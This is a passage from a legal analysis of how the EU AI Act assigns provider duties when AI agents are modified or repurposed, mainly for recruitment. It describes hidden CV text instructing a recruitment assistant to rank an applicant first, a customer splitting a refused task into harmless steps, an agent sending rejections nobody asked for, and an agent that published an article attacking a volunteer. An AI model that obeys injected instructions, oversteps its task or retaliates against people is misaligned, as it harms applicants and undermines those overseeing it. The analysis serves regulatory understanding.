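If the retailer adds no data or features but uses the system for all its vacancies, including accountants and managers, the duty probably moves to the retailer. The intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use, and the vendor assessed the system only for entry-level shop jobs. The main argument against this is that Article 3(23) requires a change *to the system*, and the retailer might say that it has only used the same system more widely. It would then be a deployer ignoring the instructions for use, which breaches a different duty. But an accountant needs a different competency profile from a shop assistant, so the retailer will usually have to change the system's settings. Under Recital 128, a change of purpose is also sufficient in itself.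 Schnurr considers the threshold unclear when a purpose expands within a single listed use, and wants the Commission to clarify it. If the vendor's documentation had covered recruitment for all jobs in retail, the duty would stay with the vendor.

In the next variant, the personnel department periodically retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, and the system's performance may shift slightly across demographic groups. If the vendor provided for retraining by customers, assessed it and set limits on the differences between groups, the vendor keeps the duty as long as the results stay within those limits. Without such a plan, a shift that bears on the accuracy or bias requirements would make the retailer the provider. The exception for learning systems may not help the retailer, because Recital 128 describes systems that adapt automatically, while here a department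 decides to retrain. However, Article 3(23) does not count a change as a substantial modification if the vendor planned it in its assessment, whether or not the change is automatic.

The retailer could also change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off through an interface that the vendor supplies. The duty would normally stay with the vendor, which built the controls and must have expected customers to use them. But Article 3(23) refers to what the vendor foresaw in its *conformity assessment*, and a vendor can offer a setting that it never assessed. If the vendor tested weights for work experience between 10% and 40% but the interface allows 90%, a retailer that chooses 90% may have made a substantial modification without knowing it. Vendors could prevent this by restricting the controls to the range they have tested.

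Finally, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version, which significantly changes the accuracy of the system's predictions. The vendor keeps the provider's duties because it made the change and was already the provider, and the retailer remains a deployer. But the vendor may have to carry out a new conformity assessment, because accuracy is a requirement for high-risk systems. It could avoid this by planning for model upgrades in the original assessment and specifying the tests that each new version must pass.

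This last case is harder if the vendor rents the model over the internet, because the model's developer may then replace it without the vendor doing anything. The developer would be a third party whose change has affected the recruitment system's compliance, so Article 25(1)(b), read literally, could make it the provider of a system it has never seen. Although the Act does not specify this, it makes more sense to hold the vendor responsible, since the vendor chose to build its product on a model that somebody else can change.

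### When there is no earlier assessment to compare with

All four answers depend on the vendor's original assessment, which shows what the vendor foresaw and what purpose it intended. A general-purpose agent usually has no such assessment, because the Act doesn't require one for a system that is not high-risk. Anyone applying rule (c) therefore has to compare the new purpose with whatever the agent's developer wrote about the old one.

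This works tolerably if the developer advertised an assistant for email and calendars, but badly if it advertised an assistant for any task. If "any task" includes recruitment, the agent was arguably high-risk from the day the developer released it, and the small firm has not changed its purpose. If the phrase does not include any particular use, everyone who gives the agent a listed job becomes a new provider. The second reading fits the Act better, because rule (c) expressly mentions general-purpose systems that are not classified as high-risk, and there would be few of these if general wording covered every listed use. But it lets the developer sell to every sector while its customers take on the high-risk duties.

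Schnurr worries that if a minor contribution to a sensitive task is enough to change an agent's purpose, the Act could turn many ordinary deployers into providers, contrary to its aim of matching duties to risk. But if a change of purpose requires a large contribution, agents could influence many hiring decisions with no provider responsible for them as high-risk systems.

The missing assessment also adds to the new provider's work. The bicycle shop can reuse the maker's old test results for anything the motor doesn't affect, but the small firm may find that nobody has tested any part of the office agent against the high-risk requirements. Once the firm has carried out its own assessment, however, it can judge later changes to the recruitment assistant against that.

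### The guidelines that have not appeared

The Commission is supposed to resolve some of this. Article 96 of the Act requires it to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification, but sets no deadline for either (Future of Life Institute, *Article 96*). The Commission said the AI Office would develop several sets of guidelines in 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*. The list reproduced in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* includes guidelines on both topics.

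By early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published either of them, even in draft, though it has made progress on related documents. It published the draft classification guidelines on 19 May, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas (*The European Commission publishes draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems*, 2026). The consultation on that draft also invited suggestions for the future guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, according to the website HumanXAI (2026). The Commission published guidelines on transparency on 20 July (Piñeiro, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, 2026), and in November it was collecting comments on a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Companies adapting agents for recruitment now have less than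 a year before the high-risk rules apply, and must interpret Article 25 themselves.

Schnurr recommends that the guidelines include examples of changes that do and do not count, and that they exempt routine updates so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. Many small updates could still add up to a large unassessed change, so the AI Office could require a periodic check on their combined effect. This would partly solve the problem but make compliance more expensive, and it is unclear who would carry out the check if several companies had made the changes.

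### Dangerous uses that are not on the list

Article 25(1) makes a company that repurposes an agent its provider only if the new use is high-risk. If the new use is dangerous but not on the Act's high-risk list, nobody takes on the duties in the table above, and guidelines can do little to change that.

Suppose the small firm adapts its recruitment assistant for private landlords, so that it scores prospective tenants on their messages and references and sends rejections to those below a cut-off. The software is nearly the same, and losing a flat can be as serious as losing a job. But selecting tenants for private housing is not a listed use, although evaluating their creditworthiness is. Another firm might adapt the original office agent to judge from photographs whether mushrooms people have picked are safe to eat. This use is not listed either, even though a mistake could kill someone.

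Under transparency rules that already apply, providers must still let people know that they are dealing with an AI and must label AI-generated content in a form that software can detect, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026). The rejected tenant may learn that she was dealing with a machine, but these rules do not require anyone to test whether its scores are fair. It is also uncertain who the provider is, because without Article 25(1) the small firm qualifies only if adapting the agent amounts to developing an AI system. Writing instructions, connecting tools and selling the result under a new name probably does, but the Act sets no threshold for how much adaptation is enough.

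The other fallback is the General Product Safety Regulation, which the AI Act leaves in force as a safety net, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 166* page. It could help with the mushroom agent, because consumers would use the agent, it could injure them, and the developer of the original office agent presumably did not foresee the danger of poisoning. If the agent counts as a product, which is uncertain for stand-alone software, the firm that adapted it would become its manufacturer and would have to analyse the risks before selling it. The regulation would not help the tenant or a rejected job applicant. The tenant would have to rely on data protection and discrimination law.

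The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a full legislative procedure, but only within the areas already listed. Tenant selection might fit under access to essential private services, but no listed area obviously covers mushrooms.

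## Which later uses must the original developer plan for, and can it rule them out by forbidding them?

The developer of the office agent sold it for email, calendars and documents. It did not intend anyone to screen job applicants with the agent, but it could easily have predicted that somebody would. Under the AI Act, an agent's intended purpose determines which rules apply to it, while reasonably foreseeable misuse determines which further risks the provider of a high-risk system must plan for. The developer of a high-risk system is not responsible for every use it could have predicted, but it cannot ignore a use just because it has forbidden it.

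### What the provider intends and what it can predict

Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and other documents. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside this purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The reference to other systems extends the definition to misconduct that no person chose, but much misuse starts with someone who wants the agent to do something.

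The small firm sells its high-risk recruitment assistant for drawing up a shortlist that a recruiter then reviews. A recruiter with three hundred applications and a deadline will sometimes accept the shortlist without opening any CVs. This counts as foreseeable misuse because it is easy to predict, even though the firm doesn't intend it and may forbid it in the instructions.

Article 9 requires the firm to evaluate the resulting risk to applicants and to reduce it through design as far as technically feasible. The assistant could, for instance, hold back each rejection until the recruiter has opened the applicant's file. If risk remains, the firm must add other controls where appropriate. Article 13 also requires the firm to warn employers in the instructions about foreseeable misuse that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, but this warning does not replace the design measures.

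As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, Article 9(3) limits this duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. Under Recital 65, a provider does not have to train the system further to deal with foreseeable misuse. Extra training may still be a good idea, but the small firm could not retrain the model.

Someone who misuses the assistant can also become a new provider, for example an employer who uses it to choose whom to dismiss. The small firm should still have foreseen this misuse and taken precautions. An authority could then ask the firm what it did to prevent this, and ask the employer for a conformity assessment.

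### A saw with its guard wedged open

The idea of foreseeable misuse comes from laws on physical products. The Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) defined it as using a machine in a way not intended in the instructions, but which may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Recital 65 of the AI Act repeats that phrase.

A hand-held circular saw, for example, has a guard that springs back over the blade after each cut. The guard gets in the way on awkward cuts, so some carpenters wedge it open with a scrap of wood. Every manual forbids this. The directive still required the manufacturer to design the saw to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk, perhaps by shaping the guard so that a wedge falls out. It also required the instructions to warn against wrong uses that experience had shown might occur. Manufacturers have plenty of such experience, because people have been injuring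 themselves with saws for a long time and a saw has a limited range of uses.

The machinery rules applied to the saw regardless of its manual, so a manufacturer that forbade awkward cuts still had to plan for carpenters who made them. Under the AI Act, by contrast, if a developer succeeds in excluding every use listed in Annex III from its agent's purpose, the agent is not high-risk under that annex. Articles 9 and 13 then do not apply, so the exclusion also removes the developer's duty under those articles to plan for customers who ignore it.

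Medical device law similarly treats software as a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. But a medical device such as a heart monitor has a specific purpose. Intended purpose fits products without one, such as ChatGPT and Copilot, poorly, according to *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, a CEE Legal Matters article by Luca Bertuzzi of the news service MLex.

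### Broad marketing under the Commission's draft

Whether a developer can exclude a use by forbidding it depends on how the authorities read the developer's documents. Paragraphs 10 to 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address this.

Paragraph 10 repeats the definition of intended purpose and distinguishes it from foreseeable misuse, which falls outside that purpose. In paragraph 11, the Commission asks providers to describe the use they envisage, "leaving no ambiguity regarding its scope and its intended use". A provider that wants its system to serve many contexts should describe them, so that it is clear whether any is high-risk.

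Paragraph 12 applies this to general-purpose systems. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, and the system will be high-risk. This is especially likely where high-risk uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's functionalities and capabilities". The provider must describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials, including instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, marketing and technical documentation. A bare statement excluding high-risk uses, for example in the terms of service, is not enough if the rest of the provider's presentation provides for or promotes them.

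The wording of Article 25(1)(c) suggests that an agent for "any task" is not high-risk until someone puts it to a listed use. The draft suggests instead that a developer who has not excluded the listed uses would be the provider of a high-risk system even before any customer repurposed the agent.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They are also still a draft, on which the Commission took comments until 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's blog post, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so by early December.

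### Two ways to sell the same agent

Suppose the developer of the office agent is choosing between two sets of sales and legal texts. The software is identical in both cases.

| Material | Broad version | Limited version |
|---|---|---|
| Website | "Give it any task your business runs on." | "Keeps your email, calendar and documents in order." |
| Customer story | A personnel manager "got through 400 applications in a weekend" | An architect's office finds old drawings and arranges site visits |
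| Instructions | Explain how to connect any business software | Explain the three functions and list unsuitable uses, such as ranking, filtering or rejecting job applicants |
| Terms of service | "Customers may not use the agent for high-risk purposes." | Repeat the list of unsuitable uses in the same words |

Under paragraph 12, the agent in the broad version is high-risk. The website offers it for everything, and the customer story promotes a use that the terms of service forbid. Deleting the story would help, but probably not enough, because the exclusion would still appear in only one document. The exclusion is also vague, since a customer who has never read Annex III will not know that sorting CVs is a high-risk purpose.

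The agent in the limited version is probably not high-risk, provided that the list also covers the other Annex III uses the agent could feasibly serve, such as marking exams or assessing whether someone can repay a loan. Sales staff would also have to keep to the list, because demonstrating the agent to personnel departments would contradict the developer's documents.

In the running example, the developer's sales material mentioned email, calendars and documents but not recruitment. That is probably sufficient, because paragraph 12 is aimed at systems that providers present as broadly applicable, and it allows them either to limit the application or to exclude high-risk uses. But a CV is a document and a rejection is an email, so an authority could find the description ambiguous, and a cautious developer would also list the high-risk uses it excludes.

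The small firm that turned the office agent into a recruitment assistant becomes a provider with the same duties under either version of the text. Under the limited version, it becomes a provider because it changed the agent's purpose. Under the broad version, the agent was already high-risk, and the firm becomes a provider because it put its own name on the agent. In that case, the developer should already have assessed the agent for recruitment, and the firm could build on that work.

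The developer's sales material matters much more to an employer that buys the office agent and uses it directly on job applications. If the material describes the agent's purpose broadly, the developer is the provider of a high-risk system and the employer is only its deployer. If the material limits that purpose, the employer has changed it and becomes the provider. Who must carry out the conformity assessment therefore depends on sales material that the employer may never have read.

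Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry called the rules on changed purpose a "massive time bomb" in Bertuzzi's article for CEE Legal Matters. In the article's hypothetical example, Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, but a customer's employee does it anyway. The employer might then become the provider of a high-risk system, and its management might not know until a rejected applicant requested her data and found out. The fine for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It isn't clear that one employee's breach of company policy would change the system's purpose, since the company has intended nothing new. A practice that managers know about and tolerate would be harder to excuse.

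A developer might forbid CV screening in general but allow it for a few clients. Bertuzzi suggests that these could count as two systems with different purposes, because it would be disproportionate to apply the high-risk rules to every other customer. Paragraph 12 does not settle this. A developer that wanted to rely on the argument would be wise to give the two versions different names, instructions and contracts.

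### Does the draft confuse intention with predictability?

Lawyers disagreed about general-purpose systems before the draft appeared. Dessislava Savova of Clifford Chance told Bertuzzi that a provider could distinguish between designing a system for a high-risk use and merely not preventing that use. On this view, most of the responsibility passes to the user, unless the provider's documentation refers to the high-risk use. Regulators might answer that a provider whose usage policy allows such a use has accepted it as a function of the system. They could also cite the Act's provision on supervising general-purpose systems, which, according to Bertuzzi, concerns systems that *can* be used for at least one high-risk purpose.

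The draft moves towards the regulators' view, and the software industry has objected. BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), a response from a lobby group for business software companies, argues that paragraphs 11 and 12, together with a later one, "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose AI systems. Software companies use contracts and documentation to tell customers what a product is for. BSA wants the Commission to take the limits set in these documents into account and to give examples of limits that are consistent enough to count. It adds that a developer may be unable to see or control what its customers do, so the company that chooses the high-risk use should be responsible for it under Article 25(1)(c).

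BSA's best argument is the wording of the Act. Article 3(12) refers to the use that the provider intends, and the Commission writes in paragraph 10 that foreseeable misuse lies outside the intended purpose. But two paragraphs later, the Commission treats reasonable foreseeability as a reason to include a use in the intended purpose. For a capable agent, foreseeability excludes almost nothing, since nearly every office task on the high-risk list is feasible and foreseeable.

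The law firm DLA Piper takes a milder view in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). It reads the draft as largely confirming that whoever directs a system to a high-risk use bears the burden. But it finds that paragraph 12 creates a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and that this "may set a high bar". Many providers advertise their products for personnel work, recruitment, legal research or public sector decisions, and could not overcome that presumption with one clause in their terms of service.

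On the other side, Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the draft as "much-needed clarity". Before it, it was unclear whether a provider could avoid the high-risk rules simply by describing its agent's purpose differently. They also point to the United States, where software providers have sometimes left end users to manage risks over which they had little practical control. The same could happen in the EU. A disclaimer takes one sentence to write, and if it were always effective, every developer would include one and pass the duties to its customers.

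BSA's own proposal shows that this worry is realistic. It would exempt any system whose provider presents it as general-purpose and not specifically developed for high-risk uses. The provider would not even have to forbid those uses. A provider could truthfully state that it had not developed its agent specifically for recruitment, then sell the agent to recruiters and leave the high-risk duties to them.

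The Commission's position is sound where a developer's materials contradict each other, as in the broad version of the office agent. Article 3(12) refers to promotional material and statements, so a provider that advertises its agent for recruitment can hardly deny intending that use. Where the developer has only written "any task", the position is weaker because it is hard to reconcile with Article 25(1)(c), and a court might well disagree with the Commission. But BSA exaggerates when it claims that the category of general-purpose systems would disappear. The limited version of the agent can still do a wide range of work and is still a general-purpose system.

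The draft may also change less than either side expects. To keep the broad marketing, a developer would have to assess its agent for recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and every other listed use that the agent could serve. Few will try, and most will instead rewrite their websites to exclude those uses. The duties would still pass to customers, but with a clear warning, and developers would lose sales because of the exclusion. CEE Legal Matters reports that the most advanced buyers already examine usage policies when they negotiate a licence. One lawyer it quotes expects providers to compete partly on which uses they allow.

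### When is a use "unauthorised"?

Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (September 2026) quotes the Commission's view that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" should not by itself trigger a provider's obligations. The law firm asks how a provider can show that a use was unauthorised, beyond pointing to its usage terms, when paragraph 12 of the draft classification guidelines suggests that such terms may not be enough.

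The quotation comes from a different document, the European Commission's final *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, dated 20 July 2026. Paragraph 10, where it appears, covers providers outside the EU that have not supplied their system on the EU market but whose output ends up there. For example, an American company might offer an image generator only in the United States, and somebody might post one of its pictures on a website that Europeans read. The Commission thinks this alone should not subject the company to the transparency duties, although the authorities may still treat the picture as non-compliant.

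The passage therefore has nothing to do with whether a system is high-risk, and it does not help a developer that sells an office agent in the EU show that using it for recruitment was unauthorised. For companies outside the EU, however, the question remains open. Slaughter and May expects them to respond with strict usage terms, persistent notices to users and, where available, technical measures that limit distribution into the EU.

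Technical measures could help the developer of the office agent too, even though paragraph 12 mentions only documents and marketing. If the agent blocked connections to the software where employers keep job applications, it would be hard to argue that the developer intended it for recruitment. Customers could still paste CVs into it, but they would know they were working around a restriction.

### Misuse that is predictable only in outline

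The provider of a high-risk system has to decide which misuses are reasonably foreseeable, which is much harder for an agent than for a saw. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Employees talked the agent into steep discounts, and it repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes for less than they had cost. Months later, Anthropic repeated the experiment with better models and a second agent as "CEO", and the results in its own offices improved substantially. But when the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

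Anyone could have predicted that customers would try to get things for free, but Gardhouse and colleagues think the researchers could not have anticipated the creative methods people used. Lessons from one office also did not protect the machine in another. The provider of a capable agent must plan for almost everything if "foreseeable" refers to the general kind of misuse, but for very little if it refers to the particular trick. The definition in Article 3(13) does not specify which reading is right.

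The best solution is probably to ask about classes of harm. The provider of the vending agent needed to ask how the agent could lose money and then limit the damage, for instance with a minimum price and a spending cap. It did not need to imagine each story a customer might tell. Likewise, the small recruitment firm can ask how an applicant might be rejected without proper consideration. Requiring a person to open the file helps whether the cause is haste, prejudice or a badly written job description. This approach fits Article 9, which is about risks to people, and it produces a manageable list. It works less well when the harm depends on the details. A firm may know that its assistant could treat some applicants unfairly but not guess that one employer will use it to avoid hiring people who live far from the office.

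The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code on how model developers can comply with the Act, offers a template for this approach. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, providers of models with systemic risk must always examine four broad risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks that the model's capabilities could create. They then work through scenarios of how harm might occur and test the model with tools and other software around it, including as part of an agent. Finally, they add a safety margin for what the assessment may have missed.

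Scenarios are a good substitute for exact prediction because a developer can prepare for a type of attack without knowing who will carry it out or how. But the Code is concerned with large-scale harm, and a few hundred employers who let an office agent reject applicants could do a lot of damage without coming near its threshold. The small firm has no duties under the Code because it is not a model provider, though it could still use scenarios to plan.

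### People who work around the safeguards

Older product law was mostly written with people like the carpenter in mind. He wedges open the saw's guard to finish a job, but he does not study the saw for weaknesses or keep changing his method for long when the manufacturer improves the guard. The phrase "readily predictable human behaviour" describes him well, but it does not fit a determined attacker, who looks for whatever the provider failed to predict.

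Suppose an applicant hides a line of white text in her CV telling the recruitment assistant to rank her first. The small firm finds out and makes the assistant ignore white text. Other applicants then put the same command in the file's hidden properties or inside a photograph. Each new method is foreseeable only after someone has used it. A warning in the instructions for use does little to prevent this, because it is addressed to the employer rather than the applicant who misuses the assistant.

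A customer who works around a refusal can be equally hard to stop. A landlord who knows the office agent refuses to screen tenants can ask it to summarise some letters, put the summaries in a table and sort the table by reliability of income. None of these requests looks like tenant screening. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request, and much less well when harm arises from a long sequence of harmless-looking steps.

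Article 15 of the Act deals with attacks by outsiders better than the concept of foreseeable misuse does. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The applicant's hidden text is therefore a cybersecurity matter. The small firm does not have to predict the exact wording, but it must make the assistant resilient to instructions from people who have no right to give them. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the vulnerabilities listed in Article 15 mainly concern tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points, rather than attacks in which an agent carries out a malicious plan over time. The objection is fair, but the list is not exhaustive, and instructions hidden in a CV are close to the malicious inputs it mentions.

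Article 15 is less useful against the customer, because the customer is not an unauthorised third party. The provider can control who gets access, and the Code of Practice encourages model developers to release powerful models in stages. But once a customer has access, these measures do not control how it builds the model into an agent. The provider can then only limit what the agent can do without a person's approval and watch for suspicious patterns of use. Both can fail, so it is fairer to ask whether the provider had protected the system against the methods known at the time and reacted quickly to new ones than to treat every successful attack as proof of bad planning.

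### Companies that look for misuse and companies that do not

Article 9 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to evaluate risks found through post-market monitoring. The provider's duties therefore grow with its knowledge, because a misuse it has seen in its own records is no longer foreseeable only in theory.

Imagine two developers of office agents, neither of which has clearly ruled out its agent's use in recruitment. One studies how customers use its agent and finds that 3% of them rank job applicants with it. The other collects no such information. The first developer has written evidence that a high-risk use is feasible and foreseeable, which under paragraph 12 makes its agent more likely to count as high-risk. If it does nothing about that use, the evidence looks even worse for it, so its lawyers might reasonably have preferred that it not do the study.

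The main answer to this problem is the word "reasonably", which sets the test at what a careful provider would have foreseen. The second developer therefore cannot rely on its own ignorance. The test becomes more precise if every provider is expected to take known incidents into account. Once one company has published a case of employers using an office agent to rank applicants, no competitor can plausibly call that use unforeseeable. Saw manufacturers similarly learn from each other's accidents, often through technical standards, but the corresponding standards for high-risk AI are mostly unfinished.

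Authorities can also spread knowledge about misuse. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and how they had changed their risk assessments in response. The companies' recent incidents were not simply human misuse, but the Commission could ask the same questions about misuse. If it published the answers in a general form, smaller providers could learn which misuses to expect.

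None of this fully removes developers' incentive not to look for forbidden uses, because an authority can more easily prove what a company knew than what it ought to have known. The final classification guidelines could reduce that incentive by stating that a forbidden use does not become part of an agent's intended purpose just because the developer discovers it, provided the developer then blocks it or warns the customer. A developer that kept the revenue and did nothing would not deserve the same protection.

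### Agents outside the high-risk rules

The largest gap is for agents that are not high-risk. If the developer of the office agent adopts the limited version of its texts, it has no duty under Article 9 to ask whether customers obey them, even if it knows that some do not. A clear enough exclusion can also release the developer from its duty to help whoever repurposes the agent.

Under the Act, the small firm is the new provider and must plan for foreseeable misuse of its recruitment assistant. This is reasonable when the new provider knows that it is one and understands its customers better than the developer does. It fails when an employer starts sorting job applications with the office agent without realising that this makes it a provider. The developer had no duty to plan for that misuse, and the employer doesn't know that it has this duty itself.

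Other rules partly fill the gap. The General Product Safety Regulation requires consumer products to be safe under normal *or reasonably foreseeable* conditions of use, whether or not they are classed as high-risk. If the regulation covers stand-alone software, the developer of a household agent would have to consider that people will ask the agent which mushrooms they can eat. The regulation does not fill the gap for an employer's office agent, though. Model developers that follow the Code of Practice must also consider how others could foreseeably build their model into larger systems, including agents, but only when assessing systemic risk.

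For ordinary office agents, closing the gap would probably require amending the Act. The amendment could require developers to look for listed uses among their existing customers, within the limits of what they can lawfully see, and to tell the customers with such uses that they may have become providers, without imposing the full high-risk duties on every developer. This would cost far less than a conformity assessment and would reach employers that have never heard of Article 25. If customers run the agent on their own computers, the developer could see very little of how they use it, so the warning would have to appear in the software itself.

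## Who is responsible when nobody chose the new use?

Article 25(1) can move the provider's duties to a company that renames, modifies or repurposes an agent. But an agent's work can change and become more dangerous even if no company does any of these things.

### A broad goal and an unexpected task

Suppose an employer buys the office agent for email, calendars and documents, and tells it to clear the backlog in the company's shared inbox by Friday. The backlog includes eighty applications for a job in the accounts department. The agent finds the job description on the shared drive, compares the applicants with it and emails rejections to sixty of them. Filtering job applications is a high-risk use, but the employer only asked it to clear the inbox, and the developer never advertised the agent for recruitment.

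In the general case Schnurr describes, a provider adds planning and tool use to a general-purpose system, a customer connects it to software across the whole organisation, and the system starts contributing to high-risk purposes that nobody deployed it for. Agents already do things that nobody requested. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) report in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that when a volunteer turned down an agent's contribution to a software project, the agent wrote and published an article attacking the volunteer.

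Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) ill-suited to such cases, and its wording shows why. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the rule applies to people or companies when "they modify the intended purpose". The agent cannot be one of "them", because only a person, a public authority or another body can be a provider. The agent's conduct also cannot change the intended purpose, which is defined by what the provider wrote and said. On a strict reading, the office agent has done high-risk work without becoming a high-risk system, and nobody has the duties that go with such work.

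The developer is one candidate for those duties because it designed the agent to plan its own steps and could have made it ask before sending anyone a refusal. However, Article 25(1) covers only parties other than the original provider, so an authority would have to show that the agent was high-risk from the start, for example because the developer had marketed it too broadly. That argument would fail if the developer's documents clearly excluded recruitment. The developer also may not know what arrives in its customers' inboxes.

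The other candidate is the employer, which set the goal, granted the access and could have known that applicants write to that address. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's permissions should match its task, so an agent that summarises email should be able to read messages but not send or delete them. They want the software connection to enforce this limit, because a model may not follow a written instruction. An employer that let the agent send messages without approval took an avoidable risk. But the claim that granting access changed the agent's purpose is weak. If it were accepted, almost any customer of a capable agent could become the provider of a high-risk system and find out only after the agent had sent rejections.

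Sharing responsibility would be fairer, since each company controls something the other does not. But Article 25(2) replaces one provider with another rather than creating two for the same system. Schnurr wants the Commission's forthcoming guidelines to explain how to divide responsibility between the provider of an agentic system and the operator in whose environment it acts.

Until they do, the most workable answer probably depends on when the employer finds out. Once a manager sees that the agent is rejecting applicants and lets it continue, the employer has chosen that use, and Article 25(1)(c) can apply. Before then, it makes more sense to ask whether the developer set reasonable default limits and whether the employer granted more access than the task needed. The Act's high-risk rules require neither precaution while the agent is not classified as high-risk.

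Lawmakers could instead attach duties to autonomy. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* discusses a proposal by Yousefi and colleagues to classify highly autonomous systems as high-risk whatever their field. The developer would then know its duties before the first sale. Nugteren, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, thinks the idea deserves serious consideration but would treat autonomy as a matter of degree. An agent that can only query a search engine is much less worrying than one with access to financial systems, and it also matters whether an agent can start actions long after its last instruction. Nugteren suggests that the Commission could use its power to extend Annex III, but that power is limited, so a threshold for every field would probably require amending the Act.

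### Behaviour that drifts

An agent's behaviour can also change from what its provider assessed while its job stays the same. Suppose the small firm's recruitment assistant keeps notes from one vacancy to the next, so that employers don't have to repeat their preferences. After a year, the notes record that managers rarely interview applicants who ask about part-time hours, and the assistant ranks such applicants lower. Nobody has changed a setting or retrained the model, but the assistant may now disadvantage parents of young children, which the firm never tested for.

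The small firm is clearly still the provider and keeps its duties, because no other company has modified the assistant. It is unclear whether the firm must assess the assistant again, and how it would notice that a new assessment was needed.

Nannini and colleagues distinguish several ways an agent can change during use. Choosing among documented tools, or adapting to earlier messages within a session, counts as normal operation if the provider tested and documented that behaviour. Unplanned learning from data during use may be a substantial modification. The hardest case is what they call emergent behavioural drift, in which an agent finds new ways to combine its tools or, like the recruitment assistant, builds up a memory that gradually alters its work.

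The Blue Guide's test for modified software fits this drift badly, because there is no single change, the firm has not supplied the assistant again, and the firm's original risk assessment may describe behaviour the assistant no longer shows. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

They still conclude that a provider may not place a high-risk agent on the EU market if it cannot trace the agent's drift. They start from the provider's duty to show that the agent stays within the behaviour the provider assessed, or at least to detect when it does not. A language model can answer the same question differently on different days, so an odd ranking may be due to chance or to drift. To tell which, the provider must be able to reconstruct the tools, memory and rules the agent had at the time and replay the decision. If it cannot, they argue,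 it does not meet the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and post-market monitoring.

This argument is persuasive only if the changes can't be traced. The small firm could save a copy of the assistant's notes, tools and instructions every week, run the same hundred test applications on each copy, and investigate if the results changed by more than a set limit. Nannini and colleagues recommend roughly this, along with a written procedure for deciding when a change is substantial. The firm could also delete the notes after each vacancy, but it would lose a useful feature.

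They overstate their case in one respect, by describing the prohibition as current law, although the high-risk rules do not apply yet. They acknowledge that researchers have not yet published mature methods for evaluating behavioural drift in multi-agent systems. If the Act required validated methods, few such systems could be sold for high-risk uses. A court might well accept the best methods available, because Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", which is less than a guarantee.

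The Act addresses one form of drift directly. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The assistant's notes could produce such a loop. Lower rankings lead to fewer interviews for people who ask about part-time hours, and the assistant records this as further evidence of what managers want. It would be a weak defence for the firm to say that the assistant does not "learn" because its underlying model never changes, since the effect on applicants is the same.

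### Many small updates

Deliberate updates can have the same effect as drift. Suppose the firm revises the assistant's instructions every month, and each revision adds half a percentage point to the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates. The firm could easily miss each change, but after a year the gap would have grown by six percentage points.

The periodic check that Schnurr proposes would catch this only if the firm compared the latest version with the one it originally assessed. A comparison with last month's version would again show a change of only half a point.

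The firm would need to repeat its tests on a schedule, even in a year when little had happened, and a bad result would mean a new conformity assessment. It would also need to keep the original version working, or at least keep its test results, because the model's developer may have retired the old model. Some firms would respond by updating less often, which is bad if the updates fix faults.

It would be cheaper to require a reassessment only when measurements show a large enough shift from the original. The weekly copies and tests that help trace drift would supply much of the evidence. The same trigger could cover changes in behaviour that come from the assistant's notes rather than from an update.

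### Four systems in a hospital

In Schnurr's example, a hospital uses four high-risk AI systems from different vendors, each of which passed its own conformity assessment. A permitted update to one system then makes a ward alarm less reliable.

| System | What it does | What it takes from another system |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | Estimates a patient's risk of major complications, or of death within 30 days, before surgery | Nothing |
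| Anaesthesia adviser | Suggests how much anaesthetic to give during the operation | The risk estimate |
| Ward alarm | Warns staff if a patient deteriorates after surgery | The risk class, which sets how sensitive the alarm is |
| Bed planner | Helps staff to allocate beds and decide on discharges | The alarm system's estimate of deterioration |

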